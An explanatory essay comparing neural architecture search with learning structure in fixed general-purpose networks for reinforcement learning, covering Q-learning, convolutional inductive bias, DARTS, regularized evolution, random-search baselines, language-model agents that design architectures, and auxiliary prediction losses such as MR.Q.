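# Neural architecture search and learned representations as ways to fit deep networks to unknown problem structure

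## Architecture, representation and unknown structure in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most current systems store what they learn in a deep neural network, a stack of simple numerical operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training. A network whose layout suits the task can learn from much less experience. A designer who understands the task can often supply such a layout, but in many tasks nobody knows beforehand what the regularities are. Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically searches over layouts, guided by how well the candidates perform. The main alternative is to keep one general-purpose network and train its weights to capture the regularities.

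### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is a program called an *agent*, which interacts with an *environment* such as a game, a simulated body or a real machine. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. Each exchange is an *environment step*, the unit researchers use to measure experience. In a board game, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward is typically 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

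The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a win 30 steps from now adds about 0.75 to the current return.

A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on, and the variant Q(s, a) does the same for a state together with a first action. With a good Q the choice of move is easy: compare the legal moves and take the one with the highest value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the classic rule for learning Q from experience, known as Q-learning:

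Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward r just received to the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the update moves the old estimate toward the better-informed one.

For a tiny problem, Q can be a table with one entry per state and action. A board of 64 squares, each empty, black or white, has 3⁶⁴ arrangements, roughly 3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for a table. A network has to estimate values for positions the agent has never seen. Its estimates depend on which positions it treats as alike, and its architecture influences this.

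Methods differ in what experience they can use. An *on-policy* method learns only from actions that the current policy chose. The popular method proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, gathers a batch of steps, updates the policy, and then needs a fresh batch. An *off-policy* method such as Q-learning can learn from actions from any source, such as older policies, human demonstrators or an unrelated control system. It can therefore train on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. Murphy explains that the buffer reduces the data needed, because each step can be reused in many updates, and stabilises training, because random sampling breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps. However, off-policy learning can diverge when combined with a neural network and with targets that depend on the network's own estimates, as in the rule above, a combination researchers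 call the "deadly triad".

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a survey of ways to automate the design of such agents, stress that the data shift whenever the policy does. Two candidate networks for playing a game will make different moves, reach different positions and learn from different data, whereas two candidates for classifying photographs can train on the same labelled collection.

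### One pattern anywhere on the board

*Problem structure* means regularities in a task that a learner can exploit. For example, in a game on an 8 by 8 board, a stone with enemy stones on all four sides might matter equally wherever it occurs. This pattern is local because it fits in a 3 by 3 window, and its equal importance everywhere makes the game symmetric under shifts. Other tasks have different structure, such as parts that do not affect one another.

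Suppose the first layer of a network reads the board as 64 numbers and puts out 64 numbers, one per square, which ought to be high where the pattern is present. Three designs for this layer differ only in which connections exist and which of them share a weight. (The counts ignore biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs.)

| Layer | What each output reads | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | All 64 squares, with its own weights | 64 × 64 = 4,096 |
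| Locally connected | Its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, with its own weights | 484 |
| Convolution | Its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, with the same weights everywhere | 9 |

The middle figure is 484 rather than 64 × 9 = 576 because windows at the edge hang over the side of the board.

Each row of the table is an *architecture*, a layout of layers, connections and operations fixed before training sets the weights. A *representation* is what the trained network computes from its input. If the player's own stones are coded as 1, enemy stones as −1 and empty squares as 0, a 3×3 convolution with weight 1 in the centre, −1 on the four sides and 0 in the corners outputs its maximum, 5, exactly where the pattern occurs (squares on the edge need separate treatment). The resulting map of outputs is a learned feature, and the same architecture with different weights would detect something else.

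The dense layer can compute this map too. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* that any convolution can be turned into a dense layer with identical behaviour by copying the shared weights into the right places and setting all the others to zero. On the 8 by 8 board, 484 of the 4,096 entries are copies of the nine shared weights and the other 3,612 are zero. But each output of the dense layer has its own 64 weights, so what training learns about the pattern on one square does not carry over to the other 63, and the layer has to learn the repetition from data, one square at a time.

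A dense network may fail to learn a problem's structure from data. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled about 72% of new images correctly. The equivalent dense network, trained from scratch, reached between 55% and 58% (the paper gives two figures). When its training started from the converted weights of an untrained convolutional network, it reached 62.5%. When they kept the convolutional constraint for about 20 passes through the data before lifting it, the dense network matched or beat the convolutional one. The dense network's possible weights therefore included good solutions that ordinary training missed. The tests used small image classifiers and one fixed learning rate for most comparisons, so the ranking of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

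The convolution adds what is generally called an *inductive bias*. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define this as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the observed data. An inductive bias often reduces the number of examples an algorithm needs but makes it less flexible, and a bias that does not match the task can make performance worse. Inductive bias can also come from the data, as part of it did in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. The rules of Go do not change when the board is rotated or reflected, so its designers trained it on eight symmetric copies of every position.

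*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) calculates exactly how much experience the right bias saves in an idealised model where the function to be learned is itself a convolution over P positions. If the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, a locally connected network goes through the same course of learning as a convolutional one but takes exactly P times as many training steps, each on a new example. For a board of 64 squares, that would suggest a factor of 64. However, neighbouring squares in real games are correlated. With correlated inputs and a learning rate tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network had lower error early on, and the convolutional network had lower error later. The factor of P is therefore better treated as an indication of how large the saving can be than as a prediction for any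 particular game.

Real board games suit convolutional networks to different degrees. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) notes that Go suits them well, since its rules are the same all over the board and depend on adjacent points. Chess suits them less, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank, castling differs between kingside and queenside, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The paper's program, AlphaZero, still used one convolutional architecture for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and it overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. A partly mismatched bias evidently did not prevent very strong play, at least with the computing power available to DeepMind.

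AlphaZero also shows that networks for different games can share an architecture without sharing learned features. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the layers that take in the board and output moves were designed by hand for each game, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### Choosing weights and choosing architectures

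In all these examples, somebody knew the rules and could reason about which layer fits, but perhaps nobody can do this for a chemical plant or an unfamiliar robot. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) points out that deep learning has already automated one part of the problem, because networks now learn the features that engineers used to design by hand. The design work then moved to the architecture. Removing the bias is possible, but *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) reports that it requires more data, more computation and larger models.

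The two levels fit into one formula, which Parker-Holder and colleagues use to define their field:

max over ζ of f(ζ, θ⋆), where θ⋆ ∈ arg max over θ of J(θ; ζ)

The right-hand part is the *inner loop*, which is ordinary training. θ (theta) is the network's weights, and J(θ; ζ) is the expected return of an agent whose network has those weights and the design ζ (zeta). "Arg max" means the weights that make J largest, which are called θ⋆. The left-hand part is the *outer loop*, which compares designs by a score f. This score is commonly the return after a fixed number of environment steps, but it can also be performance on new tasks or the speed of the finished network. In the survey, ζ may be anything from one setting to a whole algorithm. For the choice of architecture, ζ is only the layout, and the rest of the *training recipe* (learning rate, batch size, length of training) stays fixed.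 On the 8 by 8 board, ζ would be "dense" or "convolution", θ would be 4,096 or nine numbers respectively, and f might be the share of games won.

The dense layer can reproduce the convolution exactly, so its best weights are at least as good as the convolution's. If the inner loop always found the best weights, as the formula assumes, the outer loop would never select the convolution for its strength of play. Architecture affects the final return because training is imperfect and experience is limited.

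In practice, training stops when the budget ends, and the weights it has reached by then vary with the *seed*, the random number that fixes one training run. Parker-Holder and colleagues warn that even an ideal set-up will occasionally fail outright, so an outer loop that trains each candidate once may discard a good design because of an unlucky seed. Repeating runs multiplies the computation. Training twenty architectures with five seeds each, at a million environment steps per run, takes 100 million steps.

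The formula also assumes that one value of ζ is best throughout training. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training*, doubt this for reinforcement learning, because the data change and the agent's behaviour grows more complex as it improves. Their method can change the architecture several times during a single training run.

### Environment steps and computing time

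An agent's learning can be measured in environment steps, which count its actions in the world, or in computing time. In the pseudocode for Q-learning with a replay buffer in Murphy, these vary separately. The agent takes S steps in the environment, then makes G updates to its weights from stored experience, and repeats. Raising G uses more computation on the same experience. *Sample efficiency* is the performance an agent reaches for a given number of environment steps. The Atari-100k benchmark tests it directly by scoring agents on video games after only 100,000 steps.

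Steps are scarce on a real robot because they happen in real time and wear out parts, and a faster processor does not speed them up. Wan and colleagues gave a population of eight agents 150 million steps, with some extra for the version that changes architectures. A robot that acts 20 times a second would need 87 days of uninterrupted operation to take 150 million steps. So many steps were practical because they used Brax, a physics simulator that runs many copies of a task in parallel.

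In a simulator, each environment step is itself computation, so the experience and computation that an agent uses partly overlap. AlphaZero used most of its hardware to produce experience. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play games against itself and 64 to train the network on them. The 5,000 were of an older generation, so the ratio overstates the difference in computing power.

Studies of NAS for image classifiers usually report search effort in days of processor time, which is reasonable when every candidate can reuse an existing data set. In reinforcement learning, collecting environment steps can be a greater burden than computation, and processor time may not reflect it. Each on-policy candidate needs its own environment steps. Off-policy candidates can share a replay buffer, which saves steps but not computation, and learning from another agent's actions can make their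 training unstable.

Researchers take three positions on how to handle unknown problem structure. Advocates of neural architecture search would use an outer loop to choose the architecture by measured performance. Advocates of general-purpose networks would fix one flexible architecture and devote the available resources to experience and computation. This view is close to the "bitter lesson" of the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that general methods that use growing computation beat built-in human knowledge in the long run. Advocates of self-modifying networks would let a single learner add, remove or rewire its own parts during training.

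## The case for searching over architectures

Until about 2012, engineers designed features for vision systems by hand, such as edge and texture detectors, and used learning only to combine them. Networks that learned their features from data then outperformed these systems and were easier to adapt to new tasks. Advocates of neural architecture search expect search to replace hand design of architectures in the same way. Zoph and Le (2016) point out in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* that designing networks by hand still takes expert knowledge and a lot of time.

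Clune (2019) makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *AI-GAs*. He sees a recurring sequence in the history of machine learning. Researchers first try to program a system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and let an algorithm learn how to use them. Once they have enough data and computation, they have an algorithm learn the whole system, which usually performs better and applies to more problems. Clune expects this sequence to extend to the design of learning systems, and proposes "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn the architecture, the learning algorithm and the environments in which an agent trains, all of which people now design.

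Clune also argues from biology. Animal brains consist of many different modules wired together in particular ways, rather than one large, uniform, fully connected network, and evolution, a simple outer loop, produced that wiring. This shows that an outer loop can produce good learners, though evolution needed far more computation than anyone has. Clune answers the objection that search takes too much computation by noting that training deep networks was also computationally demanding in 2010 and later became routine. Search also scales well because it can use as much computation as becomes available, a point for which Clune cites Sutton's bitter lesson. Clune is less confident about timing and expects hand-designed systems to remain more useful in the near to middle term.

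Search is attractive for problems with unknown structure because measuring how well architectures perform can replace insight into the problem. In the experiment by d'Ascoli and colleagues, for example, a search that tried both the dense and the convolutional layouts would have selected the convolutional one without requiring any knowledge of photographs.

However, a basic architecture search gets less feedback than feature learning does, which weakens the analogy between them. When a network learns features, every batch of data yields a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. A basic architecture search gets one number per candidate, after a complete training run. Researchers have spent much of the field's history trying to learn more from each run or to make the runs use less compute.

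### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

Elsken and colleagues divide any search method into a *search space* (the set of possible architectures), a strategy for picking candidates from that space, and a way to estimate how good each candidate is. Zoph and Le's strategy uses a neural network, called the controller, which outputs each candidate as a sequence of choices.

For each layer of an image classifier, the controller picks a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer, so a network of only six layers has about 69 billion variants, even before the controller decides which earlier layers feed into which later ones. The search then repeats four steps:

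1. The controller samples a batch of architectures, using its current probabilities for each choice.
2. Each candidate trains from scratch on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for 50 passes through the data.
3. The candidate's accuracy on 5,000 other photographs, the validation set, becomes its reward R.
4. The controller adjusts its weights θ so that choices which led to above-average rewards become more likely.

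The last step uses a rule called REINFORCE, which moves θ in the direction

average over candidates of (R − b) ∇ log P(candidate; θ)

Here P is the probability that the controller gives to the candidate's whole string of choices, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The update raises the probability of every choice in the string if R is above b and lowers it if R is below b. Because the rule does not separate the effects of individual choices, it needs many candidates to average out the errors.

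The "reinforcement learning" in the title refers to the search. The candidates were image classifiers and a language-modelling component, none of which acted in an environment. Elsken and colleagues prefer to view the controller's whole string as a single action with a single reward, because nothing happens between one choice and the next.

The search trained 12,800 candidate architectures, 800 at a time, and the best reached a test error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10. The best earlier human design with a similar layout, a version of DenseNet, had 3.74%. A newer DenseNet had already reached 3.46%, so the search roughly matched the experts but did not beat them. The 3.65% result also relied on some manual design, because Zoph and Le tuned the learning rate and other training settings for the winning architecture after the search.

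### Regularized evolution

Evolutionary search needs no controller. It keeps a population of trained networks and makes new candidates by slightly changing good ones. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) built each network by stacking copies of small modules called *cells*. Searching over cells involves far fewer choices than searching over whole networks, and people can later build a larger network by stacking more copies. A cell combines its inputs in five steps, each of which applies two operations from a list of eight. The list includes convolutions of several sizes and pooling, which summarises neighbouring values by their average or maximum.

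The algorithm starts with 100 random architectures, trains them and records their validation accuracy. It then repeats this cycle:

1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population.
2. Take the most accurate of the 25 as the parent.
3. Copy its architecture with one random change, either a different operation or a different input to an operation.
4. Train the copy, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
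5. Remove the oldest network, however good it is.

Earlier evolutionary methods usually removed a poor network. Removing the oldest network instead stops the search from settling too early on a few good candidates. It also limits the effect of lucky training runs, because an architecture can persist only through descendants, which must score well in their own training runs. This matters for noisy problems such as reinforcement learning.

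Real and colleagues trained 20,000 candidates in each search. To limit the computation, they used *proxy evaluation*, which judges a candidate by a shortened or smaller training run. The candidates were small networks trained for 25 passes through the data. Only the best 20 received *full-budget training*, at a larger size and for 600 passes. The method assumes that a ranking of small, briefly trained networks also holds for large, fully trained ones.

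The study ran evolution, a reinforcement-learning controller and random search five times each on the same space. Evolution found good architectures sooner than the controller, but according to Elsken and colleagues, both ended with a test error of about 3.5%, compared with about 4% for random search. Real and colleagues scaled up the best evolved architecture, AmoebaNet-A, and it set a record on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

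### Weight sharing and DARTS

The controller and the evolutionary search both train every candidate from scratch and then discard its weights, so even a candidate that differs from an earlier one in a single operation has to relearn almost everything. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which avoids this with a *supernet*, one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. Each candidate uses the weights along its own path, and training it updates those weights for every other candidate that shares them. ENAS used about a thousandth of the computation of standard architecture search.

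Sharing weights makes the scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that a shared weight has to work for many architectures at once, so none of them reaches its best performance during the search. A design that needs unusual weights may score poorly in the supernet but do well when trained alone.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went further and gave the search a gradient of its own. DARTS also builds a network from cells. At each connection in a cell, an ordinary search would pick one operation o from a list, such as a convolution, pooling or no connection. DARTS runs all of them on the input x and adds up the results in adjustable proportions:

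output = Σ p(o) · o(x), where p(o) = exp(α(o)) / Σ exp(α(o′))

The formula for p, called a *softmax*, turns any set of numbers α into positive shares that add up to 1. The image experiments used two kinds of cell, each with 14 connections and eight operations per connection, so 224 values of α described the whole architecture. Because small changes in α cause small changes in the output, the search can improve α by gradient descent, the same method that trains the weights.

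The problem has the two-level form of the formula in the previous section, with a loss to minimise instead of a return to maximise:

min over α of L_val(w⋆(α), α), where w⋆(α) = arg min over w of L_train(w, α)

L_train and L_val are the errors on two separate halves of the training data, and w⋆(α) is the best set of weights for the mixture α. Finding w⋆ exactly would mean a full training run for every change in α, so DARTS approximates it and alternates between two updates:

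1. Take one trial step with the weights, w′ = w − ξ ∇L_train(w, α), where ξ is a step size. Then move α in the direction that reduces L_val(w′, α).
2. Move the weights w in the direction that reduces L_train(w, α).

Splitting the data is essential. When Liu and colleagues tuned α and the weights together on all the data, the resulting architecture had a test error of 3.56%, worse than the 3.29% from picking architectures at random. With the split and the trial step, the error was 2.76%.

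At the end of the search, DARTS turns the mixture into an ordinary network by keeping the strongest operation on each connection, and then only the two strongest connections into each point of the cell. It discards the weights and trains a larger version from scratch. Removing the other operations and connections can change the network a great deal. Suppose three operations on one connection have α values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. Their shares are about 46%, 37% and 17%, so the final network keeps an operation that contributed less than half of the mixture's output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the mixture and the final design as a weakness.

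### How the cost fell

The compute needed for a search, measured in GPU-days (one graphics processor running for a day), fell by more than a factor of 1,000 in about two years.

| Search | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| First controller (2016) | 16,800 to 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A, a later controller that searched over cells | 2,000 | 2.83% |
| AmoebaNet-A, regularized evolution | 3,150 | 3.12% |
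| ENAS, controller with shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random architectures from the DARTS space | 4 | 3.29% |

The search time in the first row is the product of the 800 GPUs and three to four weeks that Elsken and colleagues report. The other search times come from Liu and colleagues, who also retrained NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A with their own recipe to make the errors comparable. But the ENAS error is the published one, and the first controller's network used an older recipe. The evolutionary search ran on slower GPUs than DARTS did, so DARTS saved less computation than the difference in search times would indicate. The DARTS search time also leaves out one GPU-day for choosing among four searches and 1.5 GPU-days for the final training.

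The amount of computation used in early searches also led to a widely repeated environmental criticism. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that one search for a language architecture, the Evolved Transformer, would emit about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly the lifetime emissions of five cars. Patterson and colleagues (2021), some of whom had worked on that search at Google, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The earlier estimate was 88 times too high because Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it used small proxies, and that it ran on average hardware in average data centres rather than Google's more efficient ones.

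### Random search as a rival

To justify its complexity, a search strategy should clearly beat random choice from the same space with the same budget. Early studies often used too weak a random baseline for this comparison. DARTS, for example, was compared with the best of only 24 random architectures. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search more fairly by starting many random candidates, stopping the poor ones early and using the saved computation on the rest. With about as much computation as DARTS, this method reached a CIFAR-10 error of 2.85%, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS was still ahead at 2.76%, but by much less than its own comparison had suggested.

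Li and Talwalkar combined random search with a supernet, a network whose weights all candidates share. They trained it on randomly chosen candidates, then picked the random candidate that scored best with the shared weights. This roughly matched DARTS on photographs and set a new record for searched architectures on Penn Treebank, a standard test of language modelling. They also checked 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most of the papers reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single search, so readers could not tell whether a good result came from the method or from luck.

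Random search did well because people had filled the search spaces with operations and layouts that already worked on images, so even a randomly chosen architecture was a decent classifier. This weakens the analogy with learned features, since much of the useful knowledge still came from people. It also limits what we can conclude from these results about unknown structure. A search among convolutional cells can adjust how a network uses locality, but it cannot reveal that a problem has no local structure. Elsken and colleagues note that prior knowledge makes the space smaller and the search easier, but may rule out designs that go beyond what people already know.

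### Language models that write architecture code

A language model that can program can write any network as code instead of choosing from a list of operations. It can then run the network, read the result and try something else. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) combines this approach with conventional search in a three-phase system called AgentNAS.

In the first phase, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) examines the data and proposes up to eight architectures at a time, each with its own training recipe. The system writes the code, trains each candidate for 30% of its intended length, and returns the scores. The model uses these scores to plan the next round, and the search continues for at most 160 evaluations. The system then trains the eight best candidates on the full budget, and the best of those becomes the starting architecture.

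In the second phase, the language model turns this architecture into a search space by dividing it into up to 20 replaceable parts, called slots, and writing up to eight alternatives for each. The largest possible space has about 10¹⁸ combinations. In the third phase, regularized evolution searches these combinations for at most 160 more evaluations, which brings the total to at most 320.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 supervised tasks, which included photographs, heart recordings, satellite images, DNA and fluid flow. It beat all the published results in the comparison on 11 of them, including those from architectures that experts had designed for the specific task. The starting architecture alone did so on ten. A task cost between $11.64 and $101.78, with an average of $58, and most of the money went on renting eight older GPUs rather than on the language model. AgentNAS is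 still slower than weight sharing. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it used 285 GPU-hours, compared with 9.5 for a DARTS-like method, though on a different type of GPU.

Seven of the 17 tasks come close to the case of unknown structure. For these, the language model was given no description of the problem, only the data and its dimensions, the loss, and whether a higher or lower score was better. It correctly identified the subject of only one, a chess task. AgentNAS still had the best result on three of the seven, and an average error of 13.1%, against 15.0% for a baseline that took the best of six conventional searches on each task. Knowing the subject could help a great deal, though. In one task, each colour channel of an image contains a handwritten digit, and the label is based on the sum of the digits. The error fell from 2.42% to 0.88% when the model was given this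 information.

#### Recipe or architecture

Because the language model chose training recipes as well as architectures, the gains might have come from better training. Jeong and colleagues checked this on six tasks by keeping the first architecture the model had proposed and spending 160 evaluations on improving only its recipe. They compared the result with the normal first phase, which spent 160 evaluations on both the architecture and the recipe. They also repeated the full process with ten seeds to see how much the third phase, the conventional search, added. Lower numbers are better.

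| Task | Recipe only | Architecture and recipe | Ten-seed mean before the NAS phase | Ten-seed mean after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs projected onto a sphere | 68.4% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| Number of different classes in four tiled photographs | 57.2% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Outcome of a chess game from an endgame position | 40.9% | 33.8% | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 10.3% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
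| Language of a group of encoded words | 0.27% | 0.85% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0057 | 0.0066 |

Changing the architecture as well as the recipe helped on five of the six tasks, and the gain was very large on the tiled photographs. Results from a second control were more mixed. Jeong and colleagues retrained their final architectures with the recipe of einspace, an earlier method that evolves networks from basic operations. The architectures still beat einspace on four of the six tasks, and on the chess task they kept their whole lead. On the sphere task, their lead shrank from about 28 percentage points to 7.5, so most of it had depended on the recipe. This test may be somewhat harsh, since the system had chosen each architecture and recipe to work together.

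Conventional search contributed less than the language model in the ten-seed results. The NAS phase brought statistically significant gains on three tasks (the sphere, the tiles and chess) and none on the other three, where the average test error rose slightly. Running six tests makes it more likely that at least one gain will appear significant by chance, and only the chess gain would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The headline results on the 17 tasks also come from single runs. On the sphere task, the headline error was 38.7%, but the ten-seed average was 45.2%, which still beats the best earlier result of 48.2%. On the language task, the ten-seed average only ties with the best earlier method.

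#### The search space mattered most

Jeong and colleagues also replaced regularized evolution with random search in the third phase, and each method did better on three of the six tasks. The space made a much larger difference. On the tiled photographs, random search reached an error of 11.3% after 160 evaluations in the language model's space, compared with 69.1% after 1,000 evaluations in einspace's much broader space. Part of this gap comes from the recipes, and part from the 160 evaluations that had already gone into the starting architecture. Still, the result agrees with the earlier findings that the search method matters little once the space is good.

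AgentNAS automates the step that people used to do by hand, but it still relies on human knowledge, because the language model learned about architectures from the research literature. For the equations of fluid flow, it proposed a Fourier neural operator, a type of network that researchers had already developed for such equations. It is less clear how well this would work on a problem unlike anything in the literature. All 17 tasks also come with fixed data, unlike reinforcement learning tasks.

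In *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write complete architectures without a separate search space. They arrange the designs in a tree, where each new design is a variation on an earlier one. The system chooses which branch to develop based on the best few results among a design's descendants, so a weak design can still be chosen later if its variations do well. It reached test errors of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, and beat the competitors listed in the paper on six medical image datasets. All of these are image-classification tasks, for which there are already many good published designs to build on.

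### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is a much simpler loop. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes it as a language-model agent editing a single file that defines and trains a small language model. The edited program runs for five minutes and measures how well the trained model predicts unseen text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. An edit can alter the architecture, the learning rate or anything else in the file, so the loop searches architecture and training recipe together without separating their effects. The five-minute limit makes the comparison practical, but it favours designs that learn quickly over ones that would be better after a week.

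Jain and colleagues propose training the agent with reinforcement learning to choose better edits. Their reported results are hard to rely on because the paper describes adjusting Claude Sonnet 4's weights, which Anthropic has not released.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) present a more informative follow-up case study in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They gave one agent a similar keep-or-revert loop and an unusual type of image network to improve. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments over about ten weeks, using 2,400 GPU-hours. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. The agent then tried dozens of ideas with little progress until it gained access to the research literature, although other parts of the set-up changed at the same time.

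Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the loop. A rule that keeps only immediate improvements rejects any change that makes results worse at first, even if it would allow better ones later. Regularized evolution and EvoTreeNAD both avoid this problem by continuing to develop several candidates at once. The study followed one agent on one problem, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

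### Architecture search in production language models

Some language models in practical use come from architecture search, but the clearest published examples use it to make an existing model more efficient. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights and trained more efficient substitutes for the parts of each layer to imitate the originals. They then used an optimisation program to find the combination that kept the most quality within set limits on memory and speed. The resulting model has 51 billion weights, keeps 98.4% of the original's accuracy and produces text 2.17 times as fast. Nvidia also used the method for its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025.

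This kind of search starts from a large model that has already learned the structure of language and identifies which parts of it use more compute than necessary. Finding an architecture for a problem nobody understands is a different task. The developers of the leading closed models publish too little about their architectures for outsiders to tell whether they use search for either purpose.

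## The case for learning structure in a fixed general-purpose network

An outer loop over architectures uses environment steps to train designs that it then discards. In the earlier example of twenty architectures with five seeds each, 95 million of the 100 million steps train rejected architectures. If designers fix one flexible network beforehand, every environment step trains the agent that will be used, and the same stored experience trains both its policy and its representation.

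The argument holds only if an agent's experience already contains the regularities that a designer would like to build in. An agent that pushes objects around observes which things move together and which actions have only local effects, and a network that learns to predict these consequences has to encode the regularities in some form. But a network can still fail to learn a structure that it is able to represent. The dense network of d'Ascoli and colleagues could represent a convolution, but ordinary training did not find one. The case therefore depends on a training signal rich enough for the network to learn the structure from the data, and on networks that can grow without becoming unstable, both of which were scarce in reinforcement learning until recently.

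### What reward alone teaches

In plain Q-learning, the network's features are trained only to reduce the error in the value estimate. If two positions currently have the same estimated value, nothing trains the network to represent them differently, even if the difference will matter later.

When reward is sparse, r is zero on almost every step, so the target for Q(s, a) is γ times the network's own estimate for the next state. Early in training that estimate is arbitrary, so the network mostly learns to match its own arbitrary outputs. A board game of 60 moves yields one informative reward, the win or loss at the end. It also produces 60 new positions of 64 squares each, but training on the value error makes little use of them.

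Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) note in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* that this is very little feedback for a network with millions of weights. The value targets also change whenever the policy or the network's own estimates change, so the features have to keep adapting.

An *auxiliary loss* is an extra training objective, computed from the same experience, that trains the network's features to predict something more. In *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, a survey of ways to scale up reinforcement learning, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025) count such losses as a way to train more on existing data, since they refine the representation without further environment steps.

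### Predicting the next representation

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained features almost entirely by prediction. Their agent, MR.Q, takes short stretches of experience from the replay buffer and processes them as follows:

1. An encoder turns the first state into a list of numbers, the vector z. Researchers call this a *latent state*.
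2. A second network combines z with the action that the agent took.
3. A linear layer reads three predictions from the result: the vector for the next state, the reward, and whether the episode ended.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for the next few recorded actions, each time starting from the predicted vector instead of the real state.

The loss adds up the errors over these steps:

L = Σ over t of [ λ₁ CE(r̃ₜ, rₜ) + λ₂ ‖z̃ₜ − z̄ₜ‖² + λ₃ (d̃ₜ − dₜ)² ]

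A tilde marks a prediction, and the three λs weight the terms. The first term is the cross-entropy (CE) for the reward, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the actual reward. The second term measures how far the prediction was from z̄ₜ, the encoder's vector for the state that followed. In the third term, dₜ records whether the episode ended.

The second term supplies a vector of targets on every step, with or without reward. Because the network predicts vectors rather than pixels, it can drop irrelevant detail such as a moving background. But an encoder that mapped every state to the same vector would make the next vector perfectly predictable and useless. MR.Q reduces this risk by computing z̄ₜ with an older copy of the encoder, which the loss cannot adjust. The reward term also penalises an encoder that discards information the reward depends on.

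Good predictions of this kind should be enough for estimating values, because a value is a sum of future rewards. If z and an action determine the next reward and the next z, applying the prediction repeatedly gives all the later rewards as well. For a linear value function, Fujimoto and colleagues prove the bound

value error ≤ (reward error + w × next-vector error) / (1 − γ)

where w is the largest weight in the value function and the errors are the worst over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99, the division multiplies the errors by 100, so the guarantee is loose. It also does not cover the working algorithm, which uses a non-linear value function. When they went back to the set-up that the theory assumes, performance on the five Gym locomotion tasks, a standard set of simulated walking robots, fell by 1.47 on a scale where an established method called TD3 scores 1. The theory motivated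 the loss but does not explain the results.

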